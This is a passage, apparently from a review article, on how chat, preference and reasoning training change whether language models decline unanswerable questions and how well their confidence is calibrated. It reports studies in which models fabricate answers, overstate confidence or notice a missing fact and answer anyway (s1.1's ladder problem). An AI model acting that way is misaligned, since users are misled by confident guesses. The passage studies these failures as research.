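All of these tests used questions with known answers, and a hedged reply still gives an answer. If a question about a drug dose leaves out the patient's weight, the reply "I'm not entirely sure, but I think she needs 100 milligrams" hedges but still gives a dose that nobody can justify. A model could instead decline without expressing doubt by replying, "That depends on her weight. How heavy is she?" A reward model could penalise the first reply heavily and still score the second one well.

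Hedging and declining sometimes overlap. The hedges that Zhou and colleagues found most often in chat models' replies include "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which would be declines if the reply stopped there. Their counts from the preference datasets may therefore include some declines, but the counts don't distinguish good declines from poor ones. In their user tests, the phrasings continued with "maybe it's", which turns the phrase into a guess.

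Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested declines directly in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They used pairs from Xu and colleagues' benchmark in which one reply answers a question from supplied documents and the other declines. The documents lacked the answer in about 50 pairs, so declining was better, and contained it in a similar number, so answering was better.

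| Model | Chose the decline when the answer was missing | Chose the decline when the answer was there |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-8B (2024) | 2% | 30% |
| SFR-Judge-8B | 50% | 43% |
| Ministral-8B | 30% | 26% |
| Ministral-8B after training on such pairs | 78% | 7% |

Skywork-Reward-8B, an older relative of the Skywork models above, almost never chose the decline when it should have, and chose declines more often when the answer was available than when it wasn't. Length may explain part of this result, since reward models often respond to it and the two replies in a pair can differ greatly in length. SFR-Judge-8B, which was built to judge replies, did little better than chance. Preference training with a reward model like either of these would give a chat model no useful guidance on when to decline.

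The last two rows show that suitable comparisons can fix the problem. Franzone and colleagues started from 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a passage that answers it. They gave four language models ten passages per question, which either included the answering passage or excluded both it and related ones. They ranked any decline above any answer when the passage was missing, and the reverse when it was present. After rewriting some replies to even out their lengths, they used DPO to train Ministral-8B on 940 resulting pairs and 1,600 from the benchmark by Xu and colleagues.

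The trained model chose more declines when the answer was missing and fewer when it was there. If each choice is counted as a decline or an answer, d′ rose from about 0.1 to 2.2, so the model got better at judging when to decline rather than just declining more often. Training on only the preferred replies raised overall accuracy on the benchmark by 3.5 points, compared with 15.9 for DPO, which also uses the rejected replies. However, the benchmark favours DPO because it measures the same gap between two replies that DPO widens.

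Franzone and colleagues had removed the passage themselves and knew that the question had become unanswerable, so the labels in this experiment did not depend on anyone noticing a flaw. In effect, *q* was 1. Ordinary raters do not know in advance which questions are unanswerable. The experiment also measured only which of two replies a model favours, not whether the trained model would write better declines of its own.

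### Refusals in public training data

A reward model can learn to value declines only if its training data contain good ones that were preferred over other replies. Von Recum and colleagues gathered 8,650 refusals from datasets that developers use for chat training and sorted them into "cannot" and "should not". Their collection gives some idea of what public data contain. More than half of the refusals came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a million real conversations with chatbots, and most of the rest came from collections of instructions with example replies.

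These sources are chat logs and instruction sets rather than comparisons between two replies, so their refusals are examples a model might imitate in SFT, not evidence of what raters chose. The refusals include both sides of the taxonomy, but common categories dominate, and the researchers found none about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

Many of the refusals are poor examples of declining because the model often refuses in one short sentence without giving a reason, which makes it hard to tell whether it couldn't answer or wasn't allowed to. Four people independently categorised 501 of the refusals, and all four chose the same single category for only 27% of them. The researchers had picked unusually varied examples, so agreement would probably be higher on a random sample. Still, if people can't tell why a model refused, a reward model trained on similar replies may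 also fail to distinguish declines from policy refusals.

Some developers of public datasets also filter out refusals, because they want their models to refuse less than proprietary ones. This removes responses that ask the user for a missing fact along with unhelpful policy refusals. A reward model trained on the remaining data would have no examples in which declining to answer was preferred to making up an answer.

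### What raters are told to reward

Raters' preferences also depend on their instructions. In 2021, Anthropic proposed that a chat assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. But when it collected comparisons for a 2022 model, raters chose the more helpful or less harmful reply, and von Recum and colleagues note that raters largely had to decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

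Google DeepMind gave more detailed guidance for Sparrow, a chatbot from the same year. Its 23 rules covered harm, helpfulness and correctness, and one group of them dealt with misinformation. A rule against misinformation gives raters a reason to mark down a fabrication, but only if they recognise it as one.

Instructions to raters can change the earlier calculation by raising the value of a good decline. If raters gave it 0.2 points instead of −0.2, fabricating would score higher on average than declining only when raters caught fewer than 40% of fabrications, rather than fewer than 60%. Instructions can also make raters more likely to catch a fabrication, for example by having them check whether the question contains everything needed to answer it before they read the replies. DeVilling recommends both kinds of change: training raters to penalise unjustified claims, and designing comparisons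 that explicitly reward appropriate uncertainty.

If training raised the reward for every decline, a model could earn that reward by refusing questions it can answer. Franzone and colleagues avoided this by ranking declines above answers only when the supporting passage is missing. Human raters could follow a similar rule if question writers recorded which questions are unanswerable and why.

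## What each training stage does to the rate of declining

Tests of models before and after each training stage suggest that chat training as a whole makes them decline more unanswerable questions. Supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower this rate, depending on its examples. Preference training raised the rate in the few recipes where researchers tested that stage separately. Training on mathematics and reasoning usually lowers it again.

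### Early evidence that chat training helps

SelfAware, a test introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023), contains 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones. Yin, Sun and colleagues took the unanswerable ones from websites such as Quora and kept only those that three analysts all judged unanswerable. Some are about unsettled science, such as whether alien life exists, and others are about the distant future, personal taste or philosophy.

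The researchers scored 20 models by F1. A model that declined every question would score 47%. OpenAI's InstructGPT models scored higher than the GPT-3 models they came from. Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models built on the original Llama, also scored higher than their base models. A Vicuna model with 13 billion parameters scored higher than a Llama base model with 65 billion.

This is evidence for chat training in general, but not for preference training, because Alpaca and Vicuna had only had SFT. The prompt may also explain part of the gap. When Yin and colleagues compared Llama with its chat versions, they told every model that "The answer is unknown" was an appropriate reply to an unanswerable question. Chat models had an advantage because they are better at following instructions. The gap between the GPT-3 base model davinci and related InstructGPT models shrank when the prompt included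 six worked examples, three of them unanswerable.

Detecting declines by sentence similarity also favoured some models. Yin and colleagues took all 16 of their reference sentences, such as "There is no definitive answer", from replies by GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, so the method could miss declines that Llama or Vicuna worded differently.

In SelfAware's best-known result, GPT-4 scored 75% and humans 85%. But GPT-4 answered only 100 of the questions, and the human score is the average of two volunteers who also judged 100. The volunteers' scores may not be on the same scale as GPT-4's. Their published precision and recall imply that 69 of the 100 questions counted as positive cases, although only 31% of SelfAware's questions are unanswerable. The human score was probably calculated with the *answerable* questions as the positive cases. If so, the volunteers would average about 74% on the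 models' scale, close to GPT-4's 75%.

UnknownBench, a 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, is more informative because it reports decline rates for both answerable and unanswerable questions. It combines three datasets, with about 6,600 unanswerable questions and 6,700 answerable ones. One has questions about invented things such as foods and animals, and another has questions with false premises. The third takes real search queries and replaces a noun with an invented word, so "What is the orange stuff on my sushi?" becomes a question about "my Wazzasoft".

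| Model | Training after the base stage | Answerable declined | Unanswerable declined | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 7.1% | 7.4% | 0.02 | 1.46 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | SFT and RLHF | 10.1% | 25.5% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 6.7% | 7.1% | 0.03 | 1.48 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | SFT and RLHF | 13.4% | 30.9% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna 13B | SFT on ChatGPT conversations | 10.8% | 32.9% | 0.79 | 0.84 |
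| Mistral 7B | None | 6.2% | 7.7% | 0.11 | 1.48 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | SFT | 17.5% | 53.8% | 1.03 | 0.42 |

The chat models decline more readily than the base models (lower c), but they are also better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones (higher d′). A lower threshold alone can't explain a rise in d′ from almost zero to 0.6 or more, and there are too many questions for the rise to be due to chance. The rates are pooled across datasets, so a model with a d′ of 0.6 may be good at spotting invented words and poor at spotting false premises.

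The base models may be better at declining unanswerable questions than the table shows. Liu and colleagues identified declines by searching for keywords, and the search flagged about 7% of the base models' responses to answerable and unanswerable questions alike, as one would expect if most of the matches were accidental. If base models sometimes decline in words that aren't on the list, the table overstates what training added.

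### Whether RLHF deserves the credit

Liu and colleagues credited both SFT and RLHF with the improvement, but their results give stronger support for SFT's role. Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 13B Chat share a base model. Vicuna had no preference training, yet it discriminated better, with a d′ of 0.79 against 0.61. The difference between the 7B versions was negligible (0.66 against 0.62).

RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. Vicuna learned from conversations that users had with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so Vicuna could have copied a way of declining that preference training had produced in ChatGPT.

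Mistral 7B Instruct improved the most. Liu and colleagues list it among the models trained with RLHF, but this seems to be a mistake. *Mistral 7B* (2023) describes the Instruct model as a simple demonstration, fine-tuned on public instruction datasets from Hugging Face, and mentions no preference training. The largest gain in the benchmark therefore appears to come from SFT alone.

SFT doesn't always have this effect. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, trained the base version of Qwen3 4B on different sets of example answers, then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people. The model refused once after SFT on Tülu 3's examples and four times after SFT on 3,468 crowd-written conversations. In both cases, only about 35% of the claims in its biographies were supported by the person's Wikipedia page.

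Becker and colleagues suspected that the example answers contained facts the base model didn't know, and that imitating them taught it to guess. To check, they split the answers in the crowd-written conversations into single claims and tested the base model on each. They then removed the claims it couldn't reliably recall, and allowed a refusal to replace an answer when too little was left. The model trained on the rewritten answers refused 252 of the 500 biographies. The share of its claims that were supported rose to 56%, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

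These people exist, so the questions are answerable and the experiment mainly concerns gaps in the model's knowledge. But it shows that SFT on ordinary answers can produce a model that almost never declines, while training on modestly rewritten versions of the same answers makes it decline half the time. The effect of SFT in any one study depends on which examples the developers chose.

### Tülu 3, stage by stage

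In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues separated the effects of SFT and preference training by running AbstentionBench on each released stage of Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions alongside answerable ones. Most come from existing datasets, but the researchers made some by deleting everything except the final question from mathematics and science problems.

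| Stage | Unanswerable declined, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Unanswerable declined, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After SFT | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

DPO, the preference stage, raised the decline rate by 10 points at both model sizes. This is the best evidence in favour of preference training so far. SFT left the average rate almost unchanged in the smaller model and raised it by 8 points in the larger one. RLVR lowered it by a point or two, a change small enough that repeating the training run might not reproduce it.

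The base models' rates are also far higher than the 7% in UnknownBench. The two studies used different models, questions and methods of detecting when a model declined. Kirichenko and colleagues used a judging model with a broad definition of declining, and it may have mistaken parts of the base models' rambling replies for caveats.

SFT and DPO raised the decline rate for most kinds of unanswerable question. But for questions with missing context, such as the dog owner's, SFT lowered the rate sharply, and the finished model declined less often than the base model. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that Tülu 3's training data contain too few questions of this kind, which fits Becker and colleagues' finding that the examples are important.

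It is less clear that DPO improved the models' judgement. Precision fell on questions about events after training, because the Tülu models declined too many that they could have answered. High precision on other questions doesn't show that judgement improved, because precision could have stayed high without any improvement. Suppose the 8B model declined 10% of answerable questions after SFT and 15% after DPO. Its d′ would have stayed at 1.1, so DPO would have made it more willing to decline without improving its judgement. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, its precision would have fallen only from 81% to 78%.

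Kirichenko and colleagues also point out that Tülu 3's developers trained it partly on CoCoNot, a dataset about when models should not comply with a request, and that AbstentionBench includes test questions from CoCoNot. Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar questions. The result supports preference training as a method, but it is weaker evidence about what human raters teach, because the developers had GPT-4o choose between most of the replies.

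Meta trained its own chat versions of Llama 3.1 from the same base models, using several rounds of SFT and DPO. Its 8B model declined 66% of AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions, against 51% for the finished Tülu model of the same size. At 70B, the two were nearly equal (64% and 66%). At 8B, the choice of training recipe made a bigger difference than any single stage of Tülu 3.

### Training on reasoning

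Kirichenko and colleagues found a much larger loss in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They compared two of these models with the ordinary chat models they came from. Llama 3.3 70B declined 66% of unanswerable questions and its reasoning version, DeepSeek R1 Distill, declined 46%. Qwen2.5 32B declined 71% and its reasoning version, s1.1, declined 43%. The average drop is 24 percentage points, which the researchers report as 24%.

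R1 Distill and s1.1 learned through SFT to imitate reasoning that DeepSeek R1 had written, so reinforcement learning didn't cause this drop directly. But DeepSeek had trained R1 with reinforcement learning, and the two models may have learned from R1 to always reach an answer.

A reasoning model can state that a question lacks necessary information and still answer it. For one of the mathematics problems, the researchers deleted everything except the question of how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall when it was 3 metres above the ground. In its reasoning, s1.1 repeatedly wrote that the ladder's length was missing. It then tried several lengths, worked backwards from the answer options, and chose 6√2 metres per second. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems, but it declined no more of the unanswerable ones, and on one dataset it declined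 fewer. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had no consistent effect.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Every problem had an answer. Each prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it couldn't answer, but only correct answers earned a point.

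All four models rarely declined before training, and they almost stopped declining after it. On the unanswerable arithmetic problems by Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% before training and 8% after. Across the four models and three test sets, the decline rate after training was 2% or less in nine of the twelve cases.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training after replacing a tenth of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a point.

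| Model | Arithmetic problems: standard training | With unanswerable problems | SelfAware: standard training | With unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Three of the four models learned to decline most unanswerable questions. Accuracy on answerable mathematics usually fell by five points or less, though the drop reached ten points on a set of 40 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly changed on arithmetic until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. It may have written "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to reinforce that answer.

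It is hard to tell whether the SelfAware results show transfer from mathematics to general knowledge, because Shi and colleagues used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, and all their answerable tests were in mathematics. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to anything other than a mathematics problem would also score close to 100%.

Their scoring also counted only "I don't know" in a box as a decline, so a reply explaining which number was missing would have counted as an answer. Standard training may have taught the models to end every reply with a number in the box, whatever came before it. Even so, the experiment links the loss to the choice of questions and rewards, not to reinforcement learning itself. *Abstain-R1* (2026) supports this, since rewarding good declines during reinforcement learning raised both the decline rate and accuracy on answerable questions.

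### When every option is wrong

Another experiment seems to show that chat training removes an ability base models had. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) gave models simple sums with two wrong answer options and told them to reply only with A or B. A model passed if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer.

The base version of Qwen2-Math-7B passed 99% of the time, and its chat version passed 16% of the time. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate fell from 80% in the base version to 39% in the chat version. DeepSeekMath-7B, which has a public version for each stage, fell from 92% as a base model to 12% after SFT, then rose to 100% after reinforcement learning.

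The base models' high scores may be misleading. The instruction to reply only with A or B ruled out the replies that counted as correct, so a model had to disobey it to pass. Chat training teaches models to follow instructions, but a base model that ignores the options and completes the sum passes without noticing anything wrong. When Góral and colleagues dropped the instruction, scores rose. Rewording it could also make a large difference. Llama 3.1 405B passed 43% of the time with the original wording, but averaged 80% over six similar ones.

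The result for DeepSeekMath is also unusual because the last stage restored what SFT had removed. The study labels that stage RLHF, but DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with no human ratings of chat replies. Broadly the same kind of training made Shi and colleagues' models stop declining. The two tests reward different behavior, though. A model can pass Góral and colleagues' test by giving the right sum, which training on mathematics should encourage. Shi and colleagues' problems are missing a number, so they have no right answer.

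Góral and colleagues also gave questions of this kind to people, who similarly tended to follow the instruction and pick a wrong option. The researchers suspect that raters do the same when they produce preference data, and found errors in about 40% of the cases they examined in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. If raters pick a wrong option this readily, they will often fail to penalise a model for doing the same.

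### Tests of newer models

In August 2026, Becker and colleagues followed OLMo 3 7B, a newer open model, through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Refusals rose at the DPO stage, as declines had in Tülu 3. OLMo 3 is a less clean test of SFT because, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), its developers started the chat version from a model that had already been through SFT on reasoning. GPT models also judged some of the pairs in its preference data, so this is again not a clean test of human preferences.

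In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 after SFT, after preference training and in their final form. On 500 multiple-choice questions, overconfidence rose between SFT and preference training in all four recipes, by 9 points on average. Overconfidence here is the average probability a model gives its chosen option minus the share of questions it gets right. The four recipes are not fully independent, because OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 share nearly the same training after the base stage.

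A model can become more overconfident and also decline more often. All of Moon's questions had answers, so a model could become too sure of its answers to such questions while getting better at rejecting unanswerable ones, such as those about winged leopards. A model may also decline because of how it has learned to phrase its replies, regardless of the probability it assigns to an answer.

Moon also asked the models 1,000 short factual questions, telling them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%. The three versions of OLMo 3 abstained on 48% to 70% of the questions, and the three versions of Tülu 3 on only 5% or 6%. The stage of training therefore hardly mattered for Tülu 3 on this test, but the difference between the two recipes was large.

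The wording of the prompt mattered even more. On a subset of 500 questions, adding a line that told models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate across all 12 versions from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, although a model that applied the rule should have abstained more often. A training stage that appears to change how often a model declines under one prompt may therefore have little effect under another.

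### The complaint that RLHF makes models refuse too little

In *Frontier LLMs Refuse Too Little, or RLHF Considered Harmful*, the mathematician Igor Rivin (2026) blames RLHF for the way leading models handle badly stated research problems. He argues that raters prefer answers over clarifying questions, so models learn to fill in whatever is missing. In one of his examples, a problem mentions a matrix A and then gives a large matrix without stating that it is A. The models treat it as A and continue without telling the user.

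Rivin also ran close to 200 problems from a commercial mathematics benchmark through an automated checker. It flagged more than half as badly posed, and about a third of those lacked something essential. The model that had attempted the problems never asked for clarification. Rivin calls these numbers preliminary, and he is promoting a tool that checks mathematics problems for such flaws. He also believes some of the benchmark's answers are wrong, but a second mathematician has yet to review those cases.

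His observation that models fill in missing details matches AbstentionBench's results on missing context. His explanation is harder to support, because he didn't compare any model before and after RLHF. When he gave nine models an ambiguous geometry problem and asked them to check it, eight listed the flaws and asked for clarification. If preference training had taught these models to overlook such flaws, asking them to check would probably not have worked so well. They may instead have learned to answer when a user asks for an answer.

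The ninth model's response described the problem as well posed and gave a solution. This was a leading model running at its highest reasoning effort, which is consistent with the losses that Kirichenko and colleagues measured after reasoning training. Their results for Tülu 3 also suggest that preference training is not the main cause, because that model's sharp drop on questions with missing context came during SFT, before preference training began.

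## Whether training changes what a model can detect or only what it says

A model can detect that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway, as the reasoning model s1.1 did when the ladder's length was missing. So when chat training makes a model decline more unanswerable questions, the model may have become better at detecting flaws or may have started to act on flaws the base model already detected.

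To find out whether training changed what a model can detect or only what it says, researchers need to measure two things besides declining. One is an internal signal, a pattern in the model's activity that differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, whether or not it affects the reply. The other is stated confidence, the number or phrase the model gives when asked how sure it is.

### Signals in base models

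Early evidence that base models detect more than they report comes from the 2023 study of invented foods and false premises by Liu and colleagues. They measured how uncertain Llama 2 was about the first token (a word or part of a word) of its reply, using the entropy

H = −Σ p log p,

where *p* is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is zero when the model is sure which token comes next, and about 2.1 when eight tokens are equally likely. It was generally higher for unanswerable questions, and the difference was larger in the base models than in the chat models. Yet the base models declined both kinds of question equally rarely, at about 7%.

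Training may not have weakened the signal, even though the difference is smaller in the chat models. A chat model may open most of its replies with the same few words, which would keep entropy low whatever the question. Many of the unanswerable questions contained invented words, which may have raised the entropy by themselves. If so, the signal wouldn't help with the dog owner's question, where every word is familiar.

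Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a more specific signal in the base version of Google's Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and compared names for which it got at least two facts right with names for which it got none. One feature was active almost only on the first group, and another almost only on the second. The second feature was active on two made-up names, the player Wilson Brown and the film "20 Angry Men".

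The researchers then changed the strength of these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown feature made the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, refuse almost every question. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers prevented the model from using this feature, it refused much less often, which suggests that the chat model normally relies on the feature. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

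Chat training can't have created these features, because they came from the base model. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. Google included examples of refusals in Gemma 2's training to reduce made-up answers, and these examples may have taught the model to connect an unfamiliar name with "I don't know". The experiment can't show whether SFT or preference training made the connection.

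The features had much less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a player or a film, it favoured "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the features shifted this answer only slightly.

### Signals behind fabricated answers

A model's internal state can also indicate that a question is unanswerable while the model makes up an answer. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three models questions, each with a passage that might or might not contain the answer. Using only 800 examples, they then trained a linear classifier to predict whether a question was answerable, based on a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's last layer.

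The researchers also tried adding a hint to the prompt, telling the model what to reply if the passage didn't contain the answer. The table gives F1 for Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, with unanswerable questions as the positive cases. The last column gives the F1 from declining every question.

| Test set | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with hint | Classifier, ordinary prompt | Declining everything |
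|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 46% | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| Natural Questions | 14% | 84% | 87% | 82% |
| MuSiQue | 7% | 67% | 78% | 57% |

With the ordinary prompt, the classifier identified unanswerable questions far better than the model's own replies did. The hint closed most of that gap by improving the replies, while the classifier's performance hardly changed. This suggests that the model could already detect unanswerable questions and only needed to be told that it could decline them. The result is most convincing for SQuAD 2.0, because on Natural Questions the hinted model scored barely higher than a model that always declines. With the hint, the share of answerable questions that models got exactly right fell by only about 7% on average, so the hint didn't simply make them decline everything.

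Slobodkin and colleagues also erased the signal from Flan-UL2's first token. The model's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50% to 31%, so the model had been using the signal to some extent even without a hint.

All three models had already been instruction-tuned, so the study can't show whether the signal existed in their base models. It does show that a model can confidently answer a question that its internal activity marks as unanswerable.

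### Two kinds of doubt

In July 2026, Wagner tested whether a model's confidence in its answer reveals that a question is unanswerable. He gave questions from SelfAware to five open-weight chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. He measured confidence from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Separately, he scored answerability with a linear classifier on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while reading the question.

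For Gemma 2 2B, average confidence in standardised units was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. A confidence threshold would therefore catch the last two groups about equally often, without distinguishing them. The answerability score instead grouped wrong answers with correct ones, averaging 0.90 for correct answers, 0.86 for wrong answers and −0.90 for unanswerable questions. Wrong answers stayed close to correct ones even when Wagner left them out of the classifier's training, so the pattern isn't just a product of how he labelled the questions.

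But SelfAware makes detection too easy. Its unanswerable and answerable questions came from different sources, and a program that used only which words a question contained could separate them well. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. The table compares the methods by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random unanswerable question as more likely to be unanswerable than a random answerable one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

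| Source of the prediction | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model if it can answer correctly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Words in the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Hidden states | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

On CREPE, the hidden states were still the best predictor, but they were much less accurate than on SelfAware, so most of the near-perfect SelfAware score must come from features of that benchmark. Confidence was almost useless for detecting false premises in real questions. It worked much better (0.90) on questions about invented countries, which made Gemma 2 less confident. This supports the suspicion that Llama 2's entropy was partly a response to invented words.

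Wagner then asked Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Without this instruction, the model challenged none of 120 false premises. With it, the model challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of 120 sound questions, for a d′ of only 0.47. Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, no better than chance. Wagner concludes that the instruction changes the model's threshold for challenging a question without changing its knowledge.

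Wagner then gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the classifier rated least answerable. Llama challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions, raising its d′ to 0.88, and Qwen's d′ rose to 0.77. Wagner says this roughly tripled the precision of Llama's challenges, but by the usual definition precision rose from 56% to 75%. Even so, the models' hidden states held information about false premises that had not been reflected in their earlier replies.

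Wagner proposes answering only when confidence and answerability are both high enough. With Llama 3.1 8B on SelfAware, this kept 75% of the correct answers while meeting limits on both kinds of error, compared with 31% for a confidence threshold alone. The test included only 16 correct answers, so these percentages are rough. All five models were chat models, so the study can't show what training added to their hidden states.

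### The dispute over GPT-4's calibration

If preference training damaged a model's ability to detect which questions it can answer, its calibration should get worse. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published plots comparing the model's probabilities with how often its answers were right. Laird, who writes about forecasting, found the plots confusing because they seemed to show that the model was well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 4 Introducing GPT 4* (2023) that RLHF was "deliberately messing up calibration", and regretted losing probabilities that could have been used to colour-code replies by confidence.

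Laird credits comments by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with clearing up the confusion. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance that the answer is A and a 20% chance that it is B. A base model outputs A with 80% probability, which is well calibrated if A is right in 80% of such cases. But a user wants an assistant to answer A every time, or preferably "probably A". If the model can answer only A or B, its best policy is always to choose A. It then outputs A with close to 100% probability, which looks overconfident even though its estimate hasn't changed.

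The formula for preference training shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and that across questions the model cannot distinguish, answer A averages 0.8 and answer B averages 0.2. With β = 0.1, fully optimised training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.6/0.1), or about 400, so the probability of A rises from 80% to over 99.9%. If the averages are instead 0.6 and 0.4, the probability of A rises from 60% to about 92%. Both probabilities are now too high, but their order is the same, so a developer could in principle still recover the model's original probabilities.

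Moon's finding that overconfidence rose after preference training in four open recipes also came from multiple-choice probabilities, so it is open to the same objection. The objection shows only that forced-choice probabilities are poor evidence about the model's underlying confidence, and doesn't prove that calibration is intact. If nothing else had changed, those probabilities should still rank a model's answers well from most to least reliable.

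*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence that is harder to explain this way. The chat version of Llama 2 70B was generally worse calibrated than the base model, and its probabilities were less useful for deciding which answers to withhold. But the measure of usefulness depends on the model's overall accuracy as well as on how well its probabilities rank its answers, and the chat version had been through SFT as well as RLHF, so the result doesn't show that preference training destroyed information.

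### Asking for confidence directly

It is more natural to ask an assistant how sure it is. Tian and colleagues compared two measures of confidence in models trained with RLHF. The first was how often the model gave the same answer when they asked a question ten times. The second was the probability the model gave its most likely answer when they asked for four guesses with a probability for each. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, on trivia questions, science questions and questions about common misconceptions.

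| Model | Trivia: repeated / stated | Science: repeated / stated | Misconceptions: repeated / stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.198 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.231 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in every case. This supports Christiano's objection, because models that looked badly overconfident by one measure gave more accurate confidence estimates by another. Some of the improvement came from asking for several guesses, which may have made the models more likely to account for the chance that their first answer was wrong.

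Better calibration didn't always make stated confidence more useful for choosing which answers to withhold. For Llama 2 on the trivia and science questions, stated confidence was less useful than repeated sampling, while for GPT-4 it was about as good or better. Tian and colleagues didn't ask any base models to state their confidence, so the study doesn't show whether preference training improved or damaged this ability.

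Liu and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. In proprietary models, higher confidence went with fewer refusals and more correct answers. These links were weaker in open-weight models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna. They describe Claude 2 as relatively well calibrated, but their published counts give a less favourable picture:

| Claude 2's stated confidence | Answers | Share correct |
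|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67 | 13% |
| 5 | 113 | 25% |
| 7 | 743 | 32% |
| 8 | 1,293 | 42% |
| 9 | 48 | 52% |
| 10 | 20 | 100% |

The ratings put the answers in the right order, but they are far too high. If a rating of 8 is read as 80%, Claude 2's expected calibration error (ECE) on these questions is about 0.36. A developer could use such ratings to decide which answers to withhold, but they would mislead a user who took them literally.

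Most users never ask a model to rate its confidence, so they have to judge it from the wording. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 stand in for a user and rate how confident replies sounded, and they checked its ratings by hand. GPT-4 gave 868 of 1,014 replies from Claude 2 the highest of five levels, but only 42% of those 868 were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) based on GPT-4's ratings is about 0.57. The models rarely hedged unless told to, so Claude 2 could give a somewhat informative confidence rating when asked and still sound certain in an ordinary reply.

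### What reward models teach about stated confidence

Reward models also give hedged replies lower ratings, so preference training could teach a model to overstate its confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding random confidence scores to replies from RewardBench, a benchmark of better and worse replies. When the researchers gave a reward model the same reply once with a high score (7 to 10) and once with a low score (0 to 3), it consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even if the reply was the worse one in its pair.

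They also compared two chat models with their versions from before preference training. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, the earlier versions gave a range of confidence scores, while the later ones gave mostly high scores. This happened with both DPO and PPO, the traditional reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

Leng and colleagues designed two corrections for PPO. One, **PPO-M**, gives the reward model extra training on replies with added confidence scores, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on replies that raters chose and low confidence on replies they rejected.

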